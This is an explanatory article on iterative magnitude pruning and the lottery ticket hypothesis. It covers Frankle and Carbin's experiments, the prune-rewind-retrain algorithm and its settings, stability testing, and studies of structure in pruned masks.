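# Iterative magnitude pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis as tools for revealing structure in trained neural networks

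## Pruning, masks and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Iterative magnitude pruning cuts a trained neural network down to a small fraction of its connections. A researcher trains the network, deletes the weakest connections, resets the rest to their early values, and repeats. Pruning was first used to save memory and computing time, but it also leaves a sparse pattern of connections that researchers can study, one produced by training rather than designed by anyone. Interest in that pattern grew after Frankle and Carbin (2018) reported in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the surviving connections, trained on their own from their original starting values, could often learn the task as well as the whole network had.

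### Weights, units and masks

A neural network is a stack of layers of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a number called the connection's weight, adds the results and a constant of its own, and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer starts out connected to every unit in the next. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across an image, and a unit is one channel, meaning the output of a single filter at all positions.

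The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network a small batch of labelled examples, measures the error with a loss function, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. This method is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

Pruning a weight means fixing it at zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero after training, since they add least to any sum. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) described three steps: train the network, remove every connection whose weight falls below a threshold, and train the remaining connections further. The first training run is meant to learn "which connections are important", and the further training sets the final weights. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*,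 had earlier removed whole units, least relevant first, partly in the hope of making a network easier to understand by describing its behaviour in terms of minimal "rules".

A mask is the record of what pruning kept: a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, with 0 for removed and 1 for kept. Suppose four weights start at 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 and finish training at 0.05, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1. Removing the smaller half gives the mask (0, 1, 1, 0). The weight that began as the largest is gone, because only its size at the end of training counts. The mask keeps no trace of the values themselves, or even of their signs. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, here one half. (Frankle and Carbin's paper uses the word the other way round, for the fraction that remains.)

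### The hypothesis

Before 2018, researchers knew that a trained network could lose most of its weights and keep its accuracy, but that the resulting sparse networks were hard to train from scratch and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin instead reset each surviving weight to its exact value before training, a step now known as rewinding, and trained the sparse network from there. Based on the results, they proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis: a randomly initialised dense (unpruned) network contains a subnetwork that, when trained on its own from its original starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps.

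The formal version runs as follows. Let f(x; θ) be a dense network with input x and weights θ, and let θ₀ be its random starting weights. Under SGD it reaches its lowest validation loss, the error on examples held back from training, at step j, with test accuracy a. Now take a mask m and train the masked network from the starting point m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, holding the mask fixed throughout. This network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there exists a mask m for which

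j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a  and  ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|,

where ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask and |θ| counts all the weights. A mask made up entirely of ones meets the first two conditions trivially, so the content lies in the last, and the definition leaves open how small "far fewer" has to be.

A matching subnetwork is a sparse subnetwork that trains to the same accuracy as the full network, within the variation between runs. Such a subnetwork, together with its original starting weights, is called a winning ticket. In the lottery metaphor, each of the enormous number of possible subnetworks is a ticket, and a few happen to get random starting weights that train well.

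### The LeNet experiment

Frankle and Carbin ran their simplest test on LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and ten outputs, which they trained to classify small images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The network has about 266,000 weights, of which only 1,000 lead to the outputs. In each round, they trained it for 50,000 steps on batches of 60 images, then removed the smallest 20 percent of the surviving weights in each hidden layer and 10 percent in the much smaller output layer. They reset the remaining weights to their original values before training again. They repeated the whole experiment five times from different random starts. Each round keeps about four fifths of the surviving weights, so seven rounds leave roughly 21 percent of the original number and fifteen leave less than 4 percent.

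The step at which validation loss was lowest, where one would normally stop training, served as the measure of learning speed. The first rounds of pruning made the network learn faster. The stopping point was earliest with 21.1 percent of the weights remaining, when it came 38 percent sooner than for the dense network. Test accuracy kept rising with further pruning, to more than 0.3 percentage points above the dense network at 13.5 percent remaining. At 3.6 percent, a subnetwork of fewer than 10,000 weights learned only as fast and classified only as accurately as the original network of 266,000. Subnetworks pruned further did worse than the original.

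The gain in accuracy is small, and MNIST is an easy task. But nearly all the networks, pruned or not, eventually classified every training image correctly, so the higher test scores mean that the pruned networks generalised somewhat better.

To test whether any small network of the right shape would have done as well, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new random starting weights from the original distribution, three times for every ticket. With 21 percent of the weights remaining, the network with its original starting values reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the reinitialised one and was half a percentage point more accurate. At that size, the reinitialised networks were already less accurate than the dense network, whereas the winning tickets maintained the dense network's accuracy until only 3.6 percent of the weights remained. Both groups had the same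 masks, and therefore the same number of weights, so the difference must come from the starting values.

In the dense network, the weights that ended up in the winning ticket moved further during training than the others, so their advantage was not that they started close to their final values.

But the mask helps even without the original initial weights. In an appendix, Frankle and Carbin compared the reinitialised LeNet tickets with subnetworks that had the same number of randomly chosen connections, and the reinitialised tickets did better. They suspected this was because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, which makes connections from the central pixels more useful than connections from the edges. They found no significant difference for their convolutional networks, whose filters pass over every part of the image. They also tried pruning by magnitude before any training, because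 weights that begin small might never have been needed. Those networks performed even worse than the reinitialised tickets. A good mask for LeNet therefore depends on information that only training supplies.

Frankle and Carbin tested only image classification on small datasets, and on their deeper networks the method failed at the usual learning rates unless training began with a warm-up. Frankle's MIT doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), reported that in large-scale settings matching subnetworks exist from a point less than 5 percent of the way through training, which is why later researchers often rewind to that point instead of to the start. He also found that accuracy drops if the weights are reinitialised or if the choice of which weights to remove is shuffled within each layer. How much of the starting values a ticket needs is still an open question, and *Find A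 Winning Sign* (2025) argues that their signs are enough. The pruning cycle has changed little, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still gives 20 percent per round as typical.

### The conjecture that training finds the ticket

In the paper, Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", a bolder idea that they labelled untested. If true, it would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, because a larger network contains more subnetworks and is more likely to include a winning one.

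The LeNet results do not establish this, because they concern subnetworks trained alone. In the dense network, the weights of a ticket at 21 percent remaining train alongside nearly four times as many others, all of which help lower the loss. The ticket's weights may well reach different values there and serve a different function. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, also distinguishes the existence of good subnetworks from the claim that SGD finds them.

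The survey also reports an objection from the researcher John Wentworth. Some subnetworks of a randomly initialised network can classify images fairly well without training, once the rest of the network is removed. But before pruning, their units also receive signals from the rest of the network. A future dog detector does not yet respond to dogs, so there is no reason for SGD to strengthen it. On this view, pruning is itself a kind of optimisation that creates the detector rather than uncovering an existing one.

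This objection seems strongest against subnetworks found by searching an untrained network. Iterative magnitude pruning selects weights after training, and the weights it keeps did move further than the rest, as the conjecture would suggest. But this is weak evidence, because a rule that keeps the largest final weights will favour weights that grew, whatever their role, as Frankle and Carbin pointed out. Daniel Filan, whom the survey cites, suggested a better test, which is to compare the subnetworks found by iterative magnitude pruning with those found by methods that never train the dense network. According to the survey, nearly identical subnetworks would be very strong evidence for the conjecture.

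In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) come closest to observing directly whether ordinary dense training selects among features already half-present at the start. They studied networks, most with 16 or 32 hidden units, that learn to evaluate logical formulas and whose internal features a researcher can read off. In these networks, training strengthens some of the candidate features and rejects others. Nobody has shown whether the same happens in an image classifier or a language model.

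If the conjecture is true, the ticket is the part of the dense network that did the learning, so researchers can study the ticket to understand the dense network. If only the hypothesis is true, the ticket is a second network that reaches the same accuracy, possibly by other means, and studying it may not explain how the dense network works.

### Where to look for structure

Frankle and Carbin proposed that a ticket's structure encodes an inductive bias suited to its task, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others. Engineers build such a bias into convolutional networks by assuming that nearby pixels are related. Nobody designs the mask that pruning produces from a fully connected network, so any regularity in it that random deletion would not produce must come from the data, the task, the starting weights or the training method. With the right controls, researchers can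 try to work out which. Pruning also leaves fewer connections to examine, for example 10,000 instead of 266,000.

Finding structure in a mask doesn't establish that the structure explains why the subnetwork trains well, or that a person can understand the subnetwork more easily. In LeNet, Frankle and Carbin found that some input pixels kept many outgoing connections and others few, which they attributed to the uninformative edges of the images. This structure may help explain why the mask beats a random one, but it doesn't make it any clearer how the network tells a 4 from a 9.

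A network can tolerate pruning without having an informative mask. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, a large enough random subset of the weights suffices for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. When almost any mask works, the details of a particular one carry little information about the task.

Researchers have looked for structure at three levels. The most direct is the position of the surviving weights. In a fully connected image classifier, each first-layer unit starts out connected to every pixel, so one can plot which pixels it keeps after pruning. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) did this for a network trained on small photographs and asked whether the surviving connections resemble the local filters of a convolutional network. To their knowledge, they were the first to analyse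 the internal structure of winning tickets in this way.

Another approach examines what single units respond to rather than how they are connected. A unit might respond to grass or car wheels, for example, and pruning might make such units more common, less common or neither. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, present these possibilities as competing hypotheses. Superfluous weights could be obscuring a simpler function, in which case removing them should make units easier to interpret. Alternatively, a network with too few weights might have to represent several concepts in the same unit, which would make its units harder to interpret.

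Other work studies how units combine. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) treat the network as a graph and look for modules, groups of units with strong connections inside the group and weak ones outside it, using networks with shuffled weights for comparison. A circuit is narrower than a module. It is a small set of a network's parts that is enough to reproduce one of the network's behaviours. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models trained to have few nonzero weights. Researchers then pruned away everything that a given simple task did not need and measured the size of the remaining circuit. Compact circuits like these are largely why interpretability researchers are interested in sparse weights today. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, considers it unclear whether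 sparsity by itself makes a network's parts more meaningful to a human reader, and tests the idea on pruned vision transformers, a type of image model that is neither convolutional nor fully connected.

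## Running the prune-and-retrain cycle

Most studies of a ticket's structure start from a mask produced by iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). The settings of the pruning run help determine which weights survive, so they matter when interpreting the mask.

### The algorithm

The version now in common use comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). Let T be the number of steps in a full training run, k the step to which the weights return, and p the fraction of surviving weights that each round removes.

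1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and set every entry of the mask m to 1.
2. Train the dense network for k steps and save its weights, θₖ. This is the rewind point.
3. Load the masked weights m ⊙ θₖ and train from step k to step T, holding removed weights at zero.
4. Rank the surviving weights by absolute value and set the mask to 0 for the smallest fraction p.
5. Discard the trained values and go back to step 3 with the new mask, until the planned number of rounds is complete.
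6. Load m ⊙ θₖ once more, train to step T, and measure test accuracy.
7. Compare the result with several runs of the dense network to see whether the subnetwork is matching.

Each rewind restores the same saved weights θₖ and resets the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to its value at step k. Each run draws a new random order for the training examples. Frankle and Carbin used this procedure with k = 0 on LeNet. When k is above zero, the starting weights are no longer random, so Frankle and colleagues call the subnetwork only "matching" and not a "winning ticket".

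The masks are nested because a weight removed in one round is never restored. Each round begins with a training run that also tests the previous round's mask, so a single experiment gives an accuracy for every sparsity level along the way.

### Sparsity and cost

If each round removes a fraction p of the surviving weights, then (1 − p)ⁿ of the original number remain after n rounds. Removing 20 percent per round leaves 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 percent, after ten rounds. Removing 30 percent leaves 0.7¹³, or about 1 percent, after thirteen. The cost is n + 1 trainings, one for each round and one for the final subnetwork, which makes fourteen in the second case. Smaller cuts are much more expensive:

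| Removed per round | Rounds until less than 1 percent remains | Trainings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 44 | 45 |
| 20 percent | 21 | 22 |
| 30 percent | 13 | 14 |
| 50 percent | 7 | 8 |

Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, give the same formula and compare the training time with that of other methods. Their ResNet-56, a convolutional network for small photographs, trains for 182 epochs, or passes through the data, so ten rounds of pruning would take 2,002 epochs. A rival method that prunes gradually during training needs 317 epochs for any sparsity, excluding the search for good settings. Sparse networks are not necessarily faster to train, because ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros until most of the weights are gone.

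### Why two small cuts can differ from one large one

A hypothetical network with eight weights illustrates the benefit of the extra training rounds. The goal is to keep two weights, either by halving the network twice or by removing six weights at once.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the rewind point | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
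| After the first training | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| After retraining the largest four | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | – | – | – | – |

One-shot pruning uses only the results of the first training run. It keeps A and B, which gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Iterative pruning first keeps A, B, C and D, returns them to 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and trains again. Suppose B had mostly offset E, and C and F had carried similar signals. Once E and F are removed, B has less to offset and ends at −0.3, while C carries both signals and ends at 1.1. The second cut therefore keeps A and C, giving the mask (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). In the last training, A and C start from 0.3 and 0.1.

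A one-shot mask is made by ranking the weights of the trained dense network, while from the second round on, an iterative mask is made by ranking the weights of a network that has already been pruned and retrained. The one-shot mask is therefore more direct evidence about the dense network, although the iterative mask usually gives a better sparse network.

### Choosing the settings

**Fraction per round.** On LeNet, Frankle and Carbin found that pruning 10 or 20 percent per round preserved accuracy and learning speed down to smaller sizes than pruning 40 percent or more. The shape of the error landscape limits how much one cut can safely remove, and retraining produces new small weights for the next cut. They chose 20 percent because it kept most of the benefit of 10 percent with less than half the compute. One-shot pruning is still reasonable at moderate sparsity. On LeNet, it took two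 training runs and produced subnetworks more accurate than the dense network at all sizes between 95 and about 5 percent of weights remaining, though iterative pruning did better at the smallest sizes.

The fraction of weights pruned can vary from round to round. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried cuts of 10 percent, 20 percent and so on at each round. They chose the largest cut for which training loss stayed below a threshold everywhere along the straight line from the unpruned to the pruned weights, but never cut less than 20 percent. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was pruned to 9 percent of its weights in seven rounds instead of eleven, with no loss of accuracy. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the reduction in rounds was modest because 20 percent was already close to the best cut in the early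 rounds.

A per-layer threshold removes the same fraction of weights from every layer. A global threshold ranks all the weights together, so some layers lose far more than others. Frankle and Carbin pruned LeNet per layer but switched to a global threshold for deeper networks. In VGG-19, a convolutional network with 20 million weights, they found winning tickets with as few as 6.9 percent of the weights using a per-layer threshold and 1.5 percent using a global one. They suspect that small layers become bottlenecks under per-layer pruning. VGG-19's first layer has 1,728 weights, while its last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. Pruning every layer to 1.5 percent would leave the first layer about 26 weights for its 64 filters.

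The choice between a per-layer and a global threshold also affects which results can count as findings. Under a per-layer threshold, the experimenter sets the sparsity of each layer, so only the arrangement of weights within a layer can be a finding. The sparsity of each layer becomes a result under a global threshold, but it needs careful interpretation. Standard initialisation gives layers weights of different typical sizes, and a layer may lose more weights just because they are smaller.

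**Retraining.** There are three main ways to retrain a pruned network. Weight rewinding, used in the algorithm above, returns both the weights and the learning rate to their values at an earlier training step. Fine-tuning keeps the trained weights and continues training at the low final learning rate. Learning-rate rewinding, which Renda and colleagues introduced, keeps the trained weights but repeats the learning-rate schedule from the earlier step. In their tests on image classification and translation, both forms of rewinding beat fine-tuning, and learning-rate rewinding matched or slightly beat weight rewinding.

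Frankle and Carbin had earlier found that resetting the weights after every round gave better tickets than continuing from the trained values and resetting once at the end. This seems to conflict with the result from Renda and colleagues, but Frankle and Carbin measured how well the final mask trains from the original starting weights, whereas Renda and colleagues measured the pruned network's accuracy after retraining by each method. Paul and colleagues later applied masks from learning-rate rewinding to weights from early in training, and these subnetworks reached the same error as before. A mask from either method can therefore be used in a lottery ticket experiment, at least when the rewind point is late enough. *Find A Winning Sign* also builds on learning-rate rewinding.

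**Training length.** The simplest policy is to train in each round for as long as the dense network was trained. Renda and colleagues found that most of the gain in accuracy comes in the first half of that time. A researcher with limited compute could therefore shorten the rounds, but with weight rewinding, a shorter round also means rewinding to a later point in training. In their one-shot tests, both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning on every network when retraining took between 25 and 90 percent of the original training time.

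**When to stop.** Pruning can stop at a planned sparsity, or continue until the subnetwork no longer matches the dense network's accuracy, in which case the last matching subnetwork is kept. The second rule depends on how large a shortfall still counts as matching. Paul and colleagues allow one standard deviation, measured across independently trained dense networks. Frankle and colleagues allow 0.2 percentage points in their comparison across sparsities. Running a few rounds past the first failure is safer because accuracy can recover. When Frankle and Carbin trained two small convolutional networks with plain SGD, accuracy fell in the early rounds, then rose and eventually equalled or passed that of the dense network.

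**Number of seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the data order. Frankle and Carbin used five seeds, and Paul and colleagues used four. The whole cycle must be repeated for each seed, so four seeds at twelve rounds require 52 trainings. Four or five seeds are enough to estimate average accuracy, but a claim about the positions of particular connections may need more, because positions can vary even when accuracy hardly does.

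### The problem with larger networks

The original procedure fails on deeper networks such as ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights and classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. When Frankle and colleagues pruned it and reset the remaining weights to their values at step 0, it reached 73.7 percent accuracy, 2.4 points below the dense network. A random mask of the same sparsity reached 73.1 percent, and the IMP mask with new random weights reached 73.4 percent, so neither the IMP mask nor the original starting values improved accuracy much.

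Frankle and Carbin worked around the problem on smaller networks by lowering the learning rate or warming it up gradually from zero. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) kept the training schedule and moved the rewind point. Resetting the weights to their values from a step between 0.1 and 7 percent of the way through training was enough. For ResNet-50, rewinding to 4.4 percent of the way through training gave a subnetwork with 70 percent of the weights removed and no loss of accuracy.

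They suspected that a sparse network is especially sensitive to noise in the first steps of training, when a high learning rate can turn one misleading batch into a large error. They tested this by training the same subnetwork twice with different data orders and measuring the distance between the final weights. LeNet tickets with 10.7 percent of weights remaining ended 2.8 times closer together than random subnetworks of the same size. In the deeper networks where IMP failed, its subnetworks ended no closer together than random ones. Rewinding to a later point in training brought them closer and raised their accuracy.

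The same paper compared each subnetwork's weights after training alone with the same weights after training inside the full network, which bears on whether a ticket learns the same thing in both settings. For LeNet, the two sets of weights were 1.6 times closer for tickets than for random subnetworks, but still far from identical.

### Error barriers and the stability test

Distance between weights is hard to interpret, because two networks can be far apart and still behave alike. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* therefore looks at the error on the straight line between them. Let E(θ) be the error rate of a network with weights θ. For two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂ and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ is a network in which each weight is a weighted average of the two originals. The error barrier is the worst error on the line minus the average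 error at its ends:

barrier(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of E(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ½[E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)].

If two networks have error rates of 8 and 10 percent and the worst mixture has 60 percent, the barrier is 51 points. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, which means every mixture works about as well as the originals.

The stability test of Frankle and colleagues applies this measure to a single network at a chosen step k:

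1. Train the network to step k and make two copies.
2. Train both to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations of the images, such as flips and crops.
3. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two results.
4. Call the network stable at step k if the barrier is below 2 percentage points.

Testing a pruned subnetwork means applying the mask to both copies of the network at step k. Each result is an average over three random starts, with three pairs of runs per start.

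Among the dense networks with standard settings, only LeNet was stable from the start. In the others, the error on the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. All of them became stable later, and the pruned subnetworks usually did so earlier than the dense networks:

| Network and data | Dense network stable from | IMP subnetwork stable from |
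|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | start | start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3 percent of training | 0.8 percent |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 percent | 1.6 percent |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16 percent | 3.5 percent |

(CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. For the two ImageNet networks, Frankle and colleagues used one-shot pruning to save time.)

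At these sparsities, the subnetworks became matching at almost the same rewind points at which they became stable, which suggests why larger networks needed a later rewind point. The mask comes from one particular trained solution. If retraining from the rewind point leads to the same region of solutions regardless of data order, the mask suits the solution that the subnetwork reaches. From an unstable rewind point, a different data order can lead to another region, where the mask may be no better than a random one.

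Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run from step k. The results did not change, which rules out, for these networks, the simpler explanation that copies made later have less time to drift apart.

The link between stability and accuracy is only a correlation, and it doesn't hold at every sparsity. ResNet-20 can lose up to 20 percent of its weights at random and still match the full network's accuracy, and VGG-16 can lose more than 80 percent, so masks in those ranges reveal little about which connections matter. With between 80 and 13.4 percent of ResNet-20's weights remaining, only IMP subnetworks matched, but they became stable and matching together only at 51.2 percent or below. Below 13.4 percent, none of the rewind points tested produced a matching subnetwork.

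Changing the stability directly is a better test. The lower learning rates and warm-up that allowed Frankle and Carbin to reset to step 0 also made the subnetworks stable from step 0. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) reported in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* that large networks can be reset to initialisation if the training method is stable in this sense. They conclude that tickets retrain to the same regions as before, and that IMP could not have found the tickets without first training the dense network.

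No single rewind percentage is right for every network, so a new network or schedule needs its own stability test. Paul and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a fast schedule of 15,970 steps, the first 5,000 of them warm-up. At high sparsity, rewinding to step 5,000 (about 31 percent of the way through) gave matching subnetworks, but rewinding to step 1,250 (about 8 percent) did not.

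A later rewind point makes structure harder to study, because more of what the subnetwork has learned comes from dense training. When its pruned subnetwork became stable, the dense ResNet-50 still had an error rate of about 55 percent, compared with 24 percent at the end of training. With 1,000 categories to choose from, even a 55 percent error rate means the network had already learned a great deal. The subnetwork inherits those early features through its weights, and the mask alone cannot show which ones. The earliest rewind point that works is therefore preferable for interpreting the mask.

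### How a run can fail

The most obvious failure is a layer losing all its connections. In a network without skip connections, the output then no longer depends on the image, and accuracy immediately drops to chance (10 percent for ten equally common classes). In a ResNet, skip connections can carry the signal past the empty layer, so the damage may look like an ordinary drop in accuracy. Counting the ones in each layer's mask after every round reveals the problem in both cases. The risk comes mainly from global thresholds, because pruning a fixed fraction of each layer cannot empty a layer until it has few weights left.

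Pruning can also disconnect single units. A unit with no incoming connections produces the same output for every image, and a unit with no outgoing connections has no effect on the rest of the network. Any weights left on these units still count as surviving weights even though they carry no information from input to output, so it makes sense to remove these units before counting weights or drawing the network as a graph.

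A subnetwork no longer matches the full network when its accuracy falls short by more than the chosen tolerance. The shortfall can look small, as it did for ResNet-50 at 73.7 percent. Comparing the subnetwork with a random mask and with reinitialised weights at the same sparsity shows whether pruning found anything useful. If all three perform alike, a later rewind point, a gentler learning rate or pruning fewer weights per round may help. Lowering the maximum sparsity takes the least compute.

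Masks can also differ between seeds even when every subnetwork matches the dense network's accuracy. To detect this, one has to compare the masks directly and check their overlap against chance. If two unrelated masks each keep 10.7 percent of a layer's weights, the second will keep about 10.7 percent of the weights that the first keeps.

Hidden units complicate the comparison because their order is arbitrary. Unit 5 in one network may play the same role as unit 212 in another, so two masks can encode the same pattern but overlap at almost no positions. To address this, a researcher can either keep the starting weights and change only the data order, so that each unit starts out the same in both networks, or compare quantities that do not depend on unit order, such as the number of connections each input pixel keeps.

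Even a stable network may produce different masks on different runs. When Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a stable subnetwork, the distance between their final weights was 25 to 45 percent of the distance the weights travel over training, depending on the network. Differences of that size could change which weights fall below the next pruning threshold. The copies still behaved alike: two stable ResNet-20 subnetworks disagreed on about 350 of 10,000 test images, compared with about 1,100 when rewound to step 0. If masks differ but the networks agree, the individual connections are probably interchangeable, and only patterns that recur across seeds can be attributed to the task.

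### Comparison with iterative hard thresholding

Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, provide evidence that the smallest matching mask is not necessarily the minimal network for a task. They compared IMP with iterative hard thresholding, a method from signal processing that fixes the number of nonzero weights, s, in advance. In its basic form, each step moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the error, keeps the s largest and sets the rest to zero. A weight at zero can grow again at the next step and displace another, whereas IMP never restores a weight it has removed. Iterative hard thresholding also uses less memory because it doesn't have to train a dense network first.

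Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci proved that, under certain conditions, the method recovers the weights of a hidden sparse network from examples of its inputs and outputs. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a single output, on random Gaussian inputs. It also allows the method to keep more nonzero weights than the hidden network has.

Their experiments went beyond those conditions, to two hidden layers, several outputs and real images. They gave IMP a gentler cut than usual, 10 percent per round. Hard thresholding almost always found the better sparse network:

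| Task | Hidden units | Nonzero weights allowed | Hard thresholding | IMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 98.85 percent correct | 50 percent |
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 10 | 100 | 99.2 percent | 50.15 percent |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 10 | 1,000 | 88.73 percent | 77.66 percent |

In the first row, a network that uses a single pixel separates zeros from ones almost perfectly. The pixel is presumably near the centre, where a 1 has ink and a 0 does not. IMP started with every pixel and ended with chance accuracy. In a test on a hidden network with ten outputs, using ten hidden units and ten nonzero weights, hard thresholding's mean squared error was about 240 times smaller than IMP's.

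These are very small networks, and narrow ones are hard to train by ordinary means. In the image-fitting experiments, IMP improved as the hidden layer grew, while hard thresholding performed about the same at every width. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci attribute this to the training problem becoming easier with more units. The two methods also trained differently parameterised networks, so the gap doesn't come only from how each chose its weights. Hard thresholding was also slower in some settings, taking 219 seconds on all ten digits compared with 69 for IMP. The results therefore don't show that hard thresholding would beat IMP on a ResNet.

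They do show that IMP can miss a much sparser solution. Frankle and Carbin's results also suggest this, since the size of the smallest ticket depended on the training settings. With the same task and dense architecture, LeNet kept its accuracy down to about 3.6 percent of its weights with the Adam optimiser, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, but down to less than 1 percent with plain SGD at a high learning rate.

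A matching IMP mask therefore gives an upper bound on the number of connections needed to do the task from these starting weights, and a smaller network might also work. A surviving connection may be unnecessary, and a pruned one may belong to a different solution that works equally well. To find out whether the subnetwork needs a particular connection, a researcher has to remove it, retrain, and see whether accuracy falls.

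## Local patterns in the masks of a fully connected image classifier

Whether a single connection survives can vary from one pruning run to the next, so single connections are poor evidence about a task. Pellegrini and Biroli (preprint 2021, extended version at the machine-learning conference ICML 2022) looked for patterns across thousands of connections in a fully connected network trained on photographs. In their masks, most first-layer units kept connections to pixels that were close together. The units with the most remaining inputs kept connections to lines and small patches of pixels, similar to the filters of a convolutional network.

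A fully connected network receives an image as a list of numbers, and nothing in its design marks two pixels as neighbours. If someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the network would learn equally well and pruning would be unaffected. A bias towards neighbouring pixels can therefore only come from training on photographs, in which nearby pixels are related.

### The network and its accuracy

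Pellegrini and Biroli used ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with nearly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so the network has 3,072 inputs. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and 1,000 outputs, one per category. The first hidden layer has 3.1 million weights, about half of the network's total.

Each training run lasted 100,000 steps with batches of 1,000 photographs, or about 78 passes through the data. After each run, they removed the smallest 30 percent of the surviving weights in each hidden layer and reset the rest to their values at step 1,000. They stopped once more than 80 percent of the units in some layer had lost all their inputs. They mostly analyzed the masks with about 4, 1 and 0.3 percent of the weights remaining, reached after nine, thirteen and sixteen rounds. The procedure takes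 a few hours on one modern graphics processor, according to the notes in *SiftingFeatures*, the code for the study.

They did not use the common practice of shifting, flipping or cropping the photographs during training. Such augmentation teaches a network that an object's position does not matter. Convolutional networks have a similar assumption built in, so if the photographs had been augmented, any resemblance to these networks might have come from the augmentation.

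The dense network classified fewer than 9 percent of the validation photographs correctly. After pruning removed 99 percent of its weights, its accuracy was above 12 percent, and the correct category was among its five best guesses about 26 percent of the time. These scores are low for image classification, but random guessing would be right only 0.1 percent of the time. Pruning improved accuracy by much more than the 0.3 percentage points that Frankle and Carbin measured on LeNet.

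The result held across a range of settings. Removing 20 percent per round instead of 30 gave the same accuracy. So did rewinding to step 500, 100 or 0, so winning tickets in the strict sense, which rewind to step 0, also have local masks. Networks with four or five hidden layers, or with layers of 256 to 4,096 units, developed the same structure, though the widest were slightly less accurate. Only training runs of 5,000 or 10,000 steps, too short to reach the best validation accuracy, gave different results. The pruned networks performed worse, but some of the local structure was already there.

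### How many inputs each unit keeps

The simplest measurement is the number of inputs that survive for each first-layer unit. If mᵢⱼ is the mask entry for the connection from input i to unit j, the count is

Cⱼ = Σᵢ mᵢⱼ.

Suppose pruning were random and kept each connection with probability u. The counts would then follow a binomial distribution, the one that describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin:

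P(C = c) = (3072 choose c) · uᶜ · (1 − u)³⁰⁷²⁻ᶜ.

Its mean is 3072u, or about 123, 31 and 10 inputs at the three sparsities. With 1 percent of the weights remaining, the standard deviation is about 5.5, so 95 percent of the units would have between roughly 20 and 42 inputs.

The real histograms have long right tails because a few units kept far more inputs than they would have under random pruning. At 1 percent remaining, the median unit had only about 20 inputs. Each round removes a fixed share of the layer's weights, so the average number of inputs per unit is the same as under random pruning, and any extra inputs one unit keeps are lost by others.

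A long tail does not by itself show that the highly connected units matter, since a unit could in principle keep many inputs just because all its weights were large. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers to a standard spread. Doubling all the weights into a unit would therefore barely change what the network computes, but it would protect those weights from pruning.

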